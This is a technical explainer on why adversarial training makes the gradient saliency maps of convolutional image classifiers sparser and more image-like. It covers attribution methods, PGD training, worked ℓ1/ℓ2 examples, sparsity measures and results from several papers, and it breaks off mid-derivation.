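# Adversarial training and the saliency maps of convolutional networks

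## Gradient saliency maps and adversarial training

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of an input picture by its influence on a classifier's output. People use these maps to check which parts of a photograph or medical scan a neural network depends on when it assigns a label. Adversarial training trains a network on images with small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible, so that changes of that size stop altering its answers. The method was originally meant for security, but it also tends to make a network's saliency maps look much more like pictures, an effect nobody had designed it to have.

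In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) computed how fast a network's error changes as each pixel's value changes, and displayed the results as an image after only clipping and rescaling them. This image looked like static for a standard model, trained on unperturbed images, but showed the object's edges and outlines for a robust model, trained to resist adversarial changes. They compared the models on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger ImageNet photographs regrouped into a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. They limited the size of the adversarial changes with two measures, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. In the main ℓ∞ setting, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images from 92.20% to 86.54%.

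This was weak evidence about the maps. Tsipras and colleagues judged them by eye on sample images and called the experiments "only exploratory".

### From image to logit

A convolutional neural network is a chain of layers. Each convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Between these steps sits a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer gives one number per class, the logit $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, in the notation of Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, roughly as follows:

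$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class.

### Four ways to make a map

The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ plainly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit at $x_0$. A colour pixel has three values, so they kept the largest derivative of the three:

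$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right|_{x_0}$$

Here $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour channel. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. On standard models the maps are noisy but informative. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, though their network had never been trained on object positions.

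The choice of output to differentiate matters a little. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability because a probability can also rise when the logits of the other classes fall, a reason they gave for a companion technique that generates an image typical of a class. Tsipras and colleagues differentiated the loss. The cross-entropy gradient for the correct class $y$ is $\sum_k p_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_y$, so it mixes the gradients of all the logits instead of isolating one.

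A derivative also has a blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated it with a network of one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the input is the only thing that raised the output at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$:

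$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the class output and $i$ indexes the input values. In the one-ReLU example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 points along the line approximate the integral well enough.

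The baseline represents the absence of signal, and for images it is usually a black picture. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is then zero wherever the image is black, so a black pixel scores zero regardless of how the network uses it. The same factor can copy edges from the photograph into the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, raised both points about any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. The second matters when comparing maps by eye, since some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that their axioms single out Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms in their place.

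SmoothGrad itself tackles the noise. Smilkov and colleagues took one pixel and plotted its derivative while they moved the image a distance too short for a person to notice. The derivative swung wildly, though the classification stayed correct throughout. They therefore proposed to average the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \xi_j), \qquad \xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

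Each $\xi_j$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. A standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well for the ImageNet network, and using more than about 50 copies gave little visible improvement.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all score individual pixels. Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, the method of *Grad-CAM* (2016), scores coarse regions, because it stops the backward pass at the final convolutional layer. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer. The method averages the derivatives of the logit over all $Z$ positions of each feature map, and uses the averages as weights:

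$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

In ResNet-50, a common image network, the final feature maps for a 224 × 224 photograph measure 7 × 7, so a saliency map computed from them has one score for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. This grid is too coarse to show pixel-level noise. Most of the difference between standard and robust models therefore appears in methods that score individual pixels.

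### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation, often invisible to a person, that makes a network misclassify it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues contrast this with random noise, which most networks tolerate in large amounts. The adversarial perturbation causes an error because of its direction, which the input gradient supplies. Simonyan and colleagues had already described their map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most, which nearly describes how to construct an attack.

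A perturbation δ is small if its norm is at most the perturbation budget ε, the largest norm that the attack may use. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest absolute change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. For a two-pixel image and δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

The two norms permit quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Tsipras and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which lets every number change by up to about 0.016. Changing them all by that much gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.87, nearly three times their ℓ2 budget of 0.314. But the ℓ2 budget lets an attack change one number by almost a third of its range if the others stay the same, and the ℓ∞ budget does not allow this.

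Each norm has a dual norm, and the dual norm is what connects attacks to saliency maps. For a gradient $g$ it is the largest value that $g \cdot \delta$ can reach when δ has norm 1 or less:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} g \cdot \delta$$

Take $g = (3, -4)$ and a budget of 0.1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack changes each pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction of its gradient, so δ = (0.1, −0.1) and the gain is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. This is 0.1 times 7, the sum of the absolute values of $g$, because the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best attack points in the direction of $g$, so δ = (0.06, −0.08) and the gain is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. This is 0.1 times 5, the Euclidean length of $g$, because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

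For a small budget ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. Tsipras and colleagues show that the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear model's score by exactly ε‖w‖₁. When they trained a linear classifier to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, adversarial training reduced ‖w‖₁ from 41.08 to 13.69. A network that resists attacks has to keep some norm of its input gradient small. That gradient is the saliency map, and which norm is kept small determines whether the map becomes sparse.

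### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attack inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum asks for the worst perturbation of each training image within the budget, and the outer minimum for the weights that do best against it. To approximate the inner maximum they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. Their CIFAR-10 setting had a budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a step size of 2 and seven steps. For one pixel value of 100 it runs like this:

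1. Start from a random point within the budget. The value may begin anywhere from 92 to 108; say 103.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value at the current point.
3. Move every value by the step size in the direction of the sign of its gradient. If the sign is positive, 103 becomes 105.
4. Project the result back into the budget. If the sign stays positive, the value goes to 107 and then to 109, which lies outside the limit, so the projection returns it to 108.
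5. After the seventh step, compute the loss on the perturbed image and update the weights to lower it. Then repeat with fresh perturbations for the next batch of images.

In a formula, with Π for the projection and α for the step size:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big)$$

The ℓ2 version steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and pulls the perturbation back to length ε whenever it grows longer.

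Training with seven PGD steps per image takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The older fast gradient sign method takes only a single step of size ε, but Mądry and colleagues found that when ε is large, a network trained on it overfits to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and has no resistance to PGD. Their support for PGD was empirical. From 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, it ended at many different perturbations with almost the same loss and no outliers. This makes it unlikely that a gradient-based attack would find a much worse perturbation, but doesn't prove that none exists. A classical theorem justifies the weight update if the loss is smooth and the worst perturbation is found exactly. Neither condition holds here, because ReLUs make the loss non-smooth and seven steps only approximate the worst perturbation, but the training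 loss still fell steadily in practice.

### What robustness costs

Tsipras and colleagues measured accuracy with and without an attack, in each case with the same budget for training and testing.

| Dataset and budget | Standard model, no attack | Robust model, no attack | Standard model, attacked | Robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
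| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 99.31% | 99.24% | 56.42% | 88.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 92.20% | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 80/255 | 92.20% | 88.38% | 8.80% | 68.69% |

Accuracy on their ImageNet subset also declined as the budget grew. The loss can be severe on harder datasets. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and saw accuracy drop from 83.32% to 66.41% on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, and from 72.02% to 54.42% on Tiny ImageNet. All these figures come from modest networks of 2017 to 2019 and don't show how much accuracy a robust image model loses in 2026.

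To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task. One feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases. Thousands of others are almost pure noise, with a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With 10,000 such features, a shift of 0.03 is enough for their average to predict the label more than 99% of the time. But an attack that moves every feature by 0.06 reverses the shift, and the accuracy of the average drops below 1%. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which would have to move by more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy on this task has at most 19% under attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier removes all weight from the weak features. Since the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, the saliency map changes from an even spread over 10,000 inputs to a single bright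 input. The theorem doesn't establish whether real photographs are like this.

Adversarial examples made with large perturbation budgets also suggest that robust networks depend on different features from standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks with budgets far larger than those used in adversarial training, such as an ℓ2 budget of 40 on ImageNet photographs after training with 1. The resulting images looked like the original photographs plus noise when made with standard models, but often looked like members of another class when made with robust models.

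Zhang and Zhu found that SmoothGrad maps of robust networks were sparser and followed the contours of objects. They then tested the networks on photographs whose textures they had replaced by style transfer while preserving the shapes. Of the Caltech-256 images that each network had originally classified correctly, the standard network still got 16.83% right and the robust network 19.75%. Both scores are low and the gap is small. A better comparison is with a control network that they deliberately undertrained to about the robust network's accuracy on ordinary images, which got only 9.75% right. Lower accuracy alone therefore doesn't produce the robust network's behaviour.

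### Three claims about a clearer map

Concluding that a clearer map is a better explanation depends on three claims that are easy to overlook, and each needs separate evidence.

Smilkov and colleagues called clearer saliency maps visually coherent, meaning that the highlights fall on the object of interest and not on the background. They judged this by eye, as did nearly everyone at the time.

A saliency map is faithful if the pixels it marks are those on which the model's prediction depends. Researchers test this, for instance, by altering the marked pixels. A map's appearance is a poor guide to its faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues conceded that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy map is the accurate one. Adversarial training complicates the comparison because it replaces the network. SmoothGrad produces a second map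 of the same model, but the crisp map of a robust model and the noisy map of a standard one describe different models, so both could be correct. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, add that visual inspection may be unreliable and that no ground truth exists to check a map against.

The last claim is that the map helps a person judge the model, for example by trusting it when it is right or noticing when it is wrong. Only experiments with people can show this. *Grad-CAM* reported one in which maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, but neither network was adversarially trained.

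## Why the maps become sparse

Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks tend to have sparse saliency maps, meaning that a few pixels have large scores and nearly all the others have scores close to zero. The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier, because its saliency map is its weight vector and the effect of an attack has an exact formula.

### The ℓ1 penalty

Suppose a classifier separates two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of w·x + b. Its margin on an image x is y(w·x + b), which is positive if the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows.

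The worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, as Tsipras and colleagues showed, so the worst-case margin is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\big(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

Lowering the loss on attacked images therefore means raising the ordinary margin, shrinking the ℓ1 norm of the weights, or both.

Take an image of five pixels, x = (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), with y = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.3. Two sets of weights do equally well on the clean image:

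| | Dense weights (0.8, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | Sparse weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case margin, ℓ∞ attack | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Worst-case margin, ℓ2 attack | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The ℓ∞ attack moves each weak pixel from 0.2 to −0.1, which turns it from evidence for the correct class into evidence against it. The strong pixel only drops from 1 to 0.7. A classifier that ignores the weak pixels therefore does better under this attack.

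An ℓ2 attack has to divide its budget among the pixels. Against the dense weights, it lowers the strong pixel by about 0.25 and each weak one by about 0.08, so the weak pixels still count in favour of the correct class. Among weights with a clean margin of 1, the best against this attack are about (0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17), none of which is zero.

In general, adding a small weight increases the ℓ1 norm much more than the ℓ2 norm. For example, raising a weight from 0 to 0.01 in a vector whose ℓ2 norm is 1 increases the ℓ1 norm by 0.01 but the ℓ2 norm by only about 0.00005. Training against an ℓ∞ attack therefore penalizes even a tiny weight in proportion to its size, so using a pixel that contributes little does more harm than good, whereas training against an ℓ2 attack barely penalizes tiny weights.

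*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the ℓ1 penalty for logistic regression and explains how many small weights can let an attack shift the score by a large amount. If $n$ weights have an average magnitude of $m$, an attack that changes each pixel by up to ε can shift the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels. For a 784-pixel digit with weights averaging 0.05 in magnitude, an attack of 0.25 per pixel can shift the score by 9.8.

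The penalty resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But adversarial training subtracts its penalty from the margin, inside the loss. Once the margin is large, the logistic loss is almost flat and the penalty has little effect, whereas weight decay keeps the same strength. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST digits with adversarial training at ε = 0.25. When they instead applied ℓ1 weight decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the training error stayed above 5%.

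"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether training on random noise works as well as adversarial training. Random changes mostly cancel in w·δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its input, so they shouldn't create the penalty on weights that adversarial training does. A network trained on random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of adversarially altered digits, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network also had more localised filters, an early sign of the sparsity that later appeared in saliency maps.

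If the penalty fades as training goes on, it might not matter by the end. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, show that it does, at least for logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. There, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit and the loss approaches zero, but the direction of the weights settles on

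$$u = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \Big( \min_i \, y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \Big)$$

In one example, two images of the same class have pixels (½, ¼) and (½, ½), and ε is ¼. Without an attack, the best direction for the weights is about (0.89, 0.45). With the attack it is (1, 0), because the attack can erase the second pixel of the first image. But the weights approach this direction very slowly. After t steps, their distance from it shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. Real training runs should therefore end with many small weights and few exact zeros.

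### Measuring sparsity

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen measures against six criteria that they borrowed largely from the study of unequal wealth. One criterion is that moving some value from a large entry to a small one must lower sparsity. Another is that multiplying all entries by the same positive number must leave it unchanged. Only the Gini index met all six. To compute it for a map with $d$ scores, take their absolute values and sort them from the smallest, $v_{(1)}$, to the largest, $v_{(d)}$:

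$$G(v) = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1} \left( \frac{d - k + \frac{1}{2}}{d} \right)$$

The index is 0 if all scores are equal and 1 − 1/d if only one differs from zero, which for an ordinary image is almost 1. The other common measure is Hoyer sparsity, which compares the two norms of the map and runs from 0 to exactly 1:

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|v\|_1 / \|v\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

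In the five-pixel example, the dense weights have a Gini index of 0.24 and a Hoyer sparsity of 0.27, while the sparse weights have values of 0.80 and 1, respectively.

A cruder method counts the share of scores below a fixed threshold, which can mislead. With a threshold of 0.1, none of the five dense weights counts as small. Dividing them all by ten puts every one below the threshold but leaves their proportions, and therefore their Gini index and Hoyer sparsity, unchanged. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so a threshold count will rise even if the pattern of the map stays the same. A viewer wouldn't notice the shrinkage, because software usually rescales each map to fill the range from black to white.

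All three measures also stay the same when a map's pixels are shuffled at random, so high sparsity can't show that the bright pixels lie on the object.

### Weak features lose their weights

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, studied how the penalty acts during training. They define the strength $a_i$ of a feature as half the difference between its average values in the two classes. Suppose a feature is independent of all the others once the class is known, and its weight already has the right sign. Then one step of adversarial training with a learning rate of 1 changes the size of this weight, on average, by at most

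$$\bar{g}'\,\big(|a_i| - \varepsilon\big)$$

The factor $\bar{g}'$ is the average slope of the loss on attacked images. It is never negative, and it is large early in training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

With ε = 0.3, the weight of a feature of strength 0.2 shrinks by at least $0.1\,\bar{g}'$ per step on average, while the weight of a feature of strength 1 can grow. Without the attack, the bound for the weak feature is positive, so its weight need not shrink. The average step moves a weight of exactly zero in the correct direction, but later steps push it back if the feature is weaker than ε. The weights of weak features should therefore stay near zero.

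This theorem describes a single average training step. Chalasani and colleagues found the weights at the end of training too hard to analyse. The independence assumption also fits photographs poorly, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The theorem allows groups of dependent features, but it then bounds only a weighted average over each group, so individual weak pixels may keep their weights.

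For a one-layer network, sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps under Integrated Gradients. With $x'$ again for the baseline image, Chalasani and colleagues derive a closed form for the score of feature i:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \big[F(x) - F(x')\big] \, \frac{(x_i - x'_i)\, w_i}{(x - x') \cdot w}$$

Each feature's score is its share of the change in w·x, so a feature with zero weight scores zero. With a black baseline and the example's dense weights, the strong pixel accounts for 80% of the output change and each weak pixel for 5%. With the sparse weights, the strong pixel accounts for all of it.

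The same formula connects adversarial training with stability. Chalasani and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the loss, along the line between an image and a perturbed copy of it, and add the largest possible total of the absolute scores to the ordinary loss. For one-layer networks with a convex loss, the result is exactly the adversarial loss:

$$L(x) + \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| \mathrm{IG}^{L}(x, x') \big\|_1 = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta)$$

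Integrated Gradients always splits the full change in the loss among the pixels. Under the worst attack, every pixel's change raises the loss, so no scores cancel and their absolute values add up to the whole increase. With the dense weights, the logistic loss rises from 0.313 on the clean image to 0.489 under attack, so the absolute scores add up to 0.176.

Maps are normally called stable if two similar images have nearly the same map when both maps are computed from the same baseline. The theorem replaces the difference between the two maps with the scores along the line between the two images, and Chalasani and colleagues justify this replacement only by intuition. The theorem therefore does not show that adversarial training is the same as training for stable maps.

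They then measured the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps for convolutional networks on three image datasets and for logistic regression on two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about spam e-mails. For comparison, they also trained models with ℓ1 weight decay. The table gives the gain in average Gini index over ordinary training and the loss of accuracy on unperturbed data.

| Dataset | Adversarial budget | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 weight decay | Accuracy lost |
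|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 on a scale of 255 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the tabular data the two methods do about equally well, as the theory predicts for models whose gradient is proportional to their weights. On the images, weight decay achieves much less. The input gradient of a deep network combines the weights of all its layers, so even sparse weights can produce a dense gradient. Adversarial training penalises this combined gradient directly, because the attack depends on it.

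The gains on images are modest in absolute terms, perhaps partly because Integrated Gradients with a black baseline already assigns zero to the black pixels that fill most of an MNIST image. Plain gradients can change more. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports that their Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255.

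### A theorem for two-layer networks

The gradient of a nonlinear network differs from image to image, so the linear argument doesn't carry over directly. The dual-norm rule for small attacks still suggests that training penalises the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes, labelled 0 and 1. They minimise

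$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(f) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

The first term is the ordinary average loss. The middle term is a form of total variation, which measures how much a function goes up and down. Multiplied by ε, it is the average harm an attack can do to the output $f$, by raising it on an image with label 0 or lowering it on one with label 1. The last term is the usual ℓ2 weight decay, λ times half the sum of the squared weights.

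If the loss is the absolute error |f − y| and the output stays between 0 and 1, the first two terms add up to exactly the adversarial loss. Suppose an image with label 0 has an output of 0.2, and an attack can raise it to 0.5. The loss of 0.2 and the possible rise of 0.3 add up to 0.5, the loss under attack.

Theorem 1 describes what happens as the number of training images and the width of the network grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero. Both must shrink slowly enough, for instance like $n^{-1/3}$ with as many hidden neurons as images, and their ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α. Then, with probability 1, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, the smallest value of

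$$F(f) = \int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \,\big(\mu_0(x) + \mu_1(x)\big)\, dx + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the image distributions of the two classes, so the integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The Barron semi-norm $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures complexity as the smallest weight-decay penalty with which a network of any width can represent $f$. The theorem thus implies that, among equally accurate classifiers, the one selected has the best balance of small gradients and low complexity.

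For a linear classifier, F reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, whose first term is the usual sparsity penalty. For a nonlinear classifier, the penalty favours functions that are flat around most images and depend on few pixels near the decision boundary, where the output has to change. For ℓ2 attacks, the formula contains the ℓ2 norm of the gradient instead of the ℓ1 norm, and the ℓ2 norm doesn't favour sparsity.

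Lunk and colleagues illustrate the selection with points in a square. In the middle of the square both labels are equally likely, so the boundary can take any path there without reducing the classifier's accuracy. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed the noise in the training points. With ℓ∞ attacks, long stretches of the boundary ran parallel to an axis. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, so along these stretches only one of its two components is nonzero. With ℓ2 attacks the boundary was also short and simple, but it ran roughly diagonally, so both components were nonzero.

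The theorem covers much simpler networks than the ones people use, with only one hidden layer and two classes. Lunk and colleagues expect it to extend to more classes and to deep residual networks, but they have not proved this. Their objective is a variant of adversarial training and equals it only for special losses. The proof also relies on weight decay to keep the weights bounded, so the weight decay must be comparable in strength to the attack penalty.

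The choice of loss also limits this explanation. As ε approaches zero, the gradient penalty only selects among equally good classifiers, so it matters only if there are several. With the absolute error, several exist wherever both labels are equally likely, because every output between 0 and 1 then has the same expected loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, is strictly convex, so under the theorem's assumptions at most one function reaches the lowest expected loss, leaving no alternatives for the penalty to select among in the limit. Any sparsity in a network trained with cross-entropy must come from the penalty's effect at an ε above zero, which the theorem doesn't cover.

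### Experiments on real images

For trained networks of realistic size, the evidence for the ℓ1 explanation is therefore experimental. The experiment closest to the theorem used a two-layer network with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. Its gradients had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. Adversarial training raised this to 0.20, and the total-variation method raised it to 0.22.

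Lunk and colleagues then trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. They varied the ℓ∞ budget, kept weight decay constant and repeated each run with five random seeds. Even small budgets, which left accuracy close to that of ordinary training, clearly lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients and increased the share of gradient values below each threshold. The results hardly differed between seeds. Publicly available ResNet-50 models, trained on ImageNet with different budgets, showed the same pattern.

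Hoyer sparsity also rose with the budget in both networks, so the scores did become more concentrated. The threshold counts alone would be weak evidence of this, because the gradients had also shrunk. However, the scores were not strictly sparse. In a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 1/255, most gradient values were tiny, but very few were exactly zero.

A second set of ResNet-18 runs tested whether the effect depends on the attack's norm. Stronger weight decay without any attack barely changed Hoyer sparsity. Training against ℓ2 attacks made the network more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of its gradients, but it did not raise Hoyer sparsity, which fell as the attack budget grew. This is good evidence for the ℓ1 explanation, because ℓ2 training made the gradients smaller without concentrating them, but it comes from one architecture and one small dataset.

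Nielsen and colleagues report from earlier work that maps of ℓ2-trained networks were better at emphasising important features, while those of ℓ∞-trained networks were better at identifying unimportant ones. This is roughly what one would expect if only the ℓ∞ attack drives weak features towards zero.

The choice of norm therefore partly determines how the map looks, and some researchers, including Gong and colleagues, have designed training penalties to give gradients a desired structure. This dependence on the norm also means that the ℓ1 penalty can't explain everything adversarial training does to saliency maps. For example, it doesn't apply to skin-lesion classifiers trained against ℓ2 attacks, and it doesn't explain why the remaining bright pixels trace the outline of an object.

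## Why the maps come to resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that a saliency map resembles its image more closely the farther the image lies from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. Adversarial training pushes training images away from this boundary. If they are right, the image-like maps that Tsipras and colleagues first noticed result from robustness, whichever training method produced it.

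### Distance and alignment

Etmann and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier at an image $x$ as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class $F(x)$:

$$\rho(x) = \inf \big\{ \|\delta\|_2 : F(x + \delta) \neq F(x) \big\}$$

The correct label plays no part in this definition, so a classifier can be robust at an image it gets wrong.

They measure resemblance by alignment, the absolute inner product of the image with its input gradient, divided by the gradient's length. With $c$ for the predicted class,

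$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S_c(x)|}{\|\nabla S_c(x)\|_2}$$

Alignment equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. It therefore doesn't change when a gradient only shrinks, as gradients do under adversarial training.

For a linear classifier without a bias, which predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, robustness and alignment are the same number. A perturbation changes the class once it has pushed $w \cdot x$ past zero. The score changes fastest along $w$, by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary is $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$ away. The gradient of the score is $w$, which makes this the alignment too. For the two-pixel image x = (3, 4):

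| Weights | w·x | Length of w | Angle between x and w | Robustness and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 25 | 5 | 0° | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 53° | 3 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 90° | 0 |

The weights (3, 4) match the image, and no other weight direction gives more robustness at this image. With weights (4, −3), the image lies on the decision boundary.

A bias breaks the equality between robustness and alignment, because it moves the decision boundary without changing the gradient. For the image (3, 4), adding a bias of 10 to a linear classifier with weights (4, −3) raises robustness from 0 to 2, while alignment stays at 0. With weights (3, 4), a bias of −25 puts the image on the boundary, so robustness falls from 5 to 0 while alignment stays at 5.

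The linear case also can't reproduce the way each of a robust network's maps resembles its own image. That requires a gradient that changes from image to image, and a linear classifier has the same map for all images.

### From linear classifiers to ReLU networks

A ReLU network without biases has such a gradient and still behaves much like a linear classifier. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from the zero image to $x$, and the logit rises linearly from zero to $S(x) = x \cdot \nabla S(x)$.

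Biases add a second term. If $b$ collects all the biases in the network, then

$$S(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x S(x) + b \cdot \nabla_b S(x)$$

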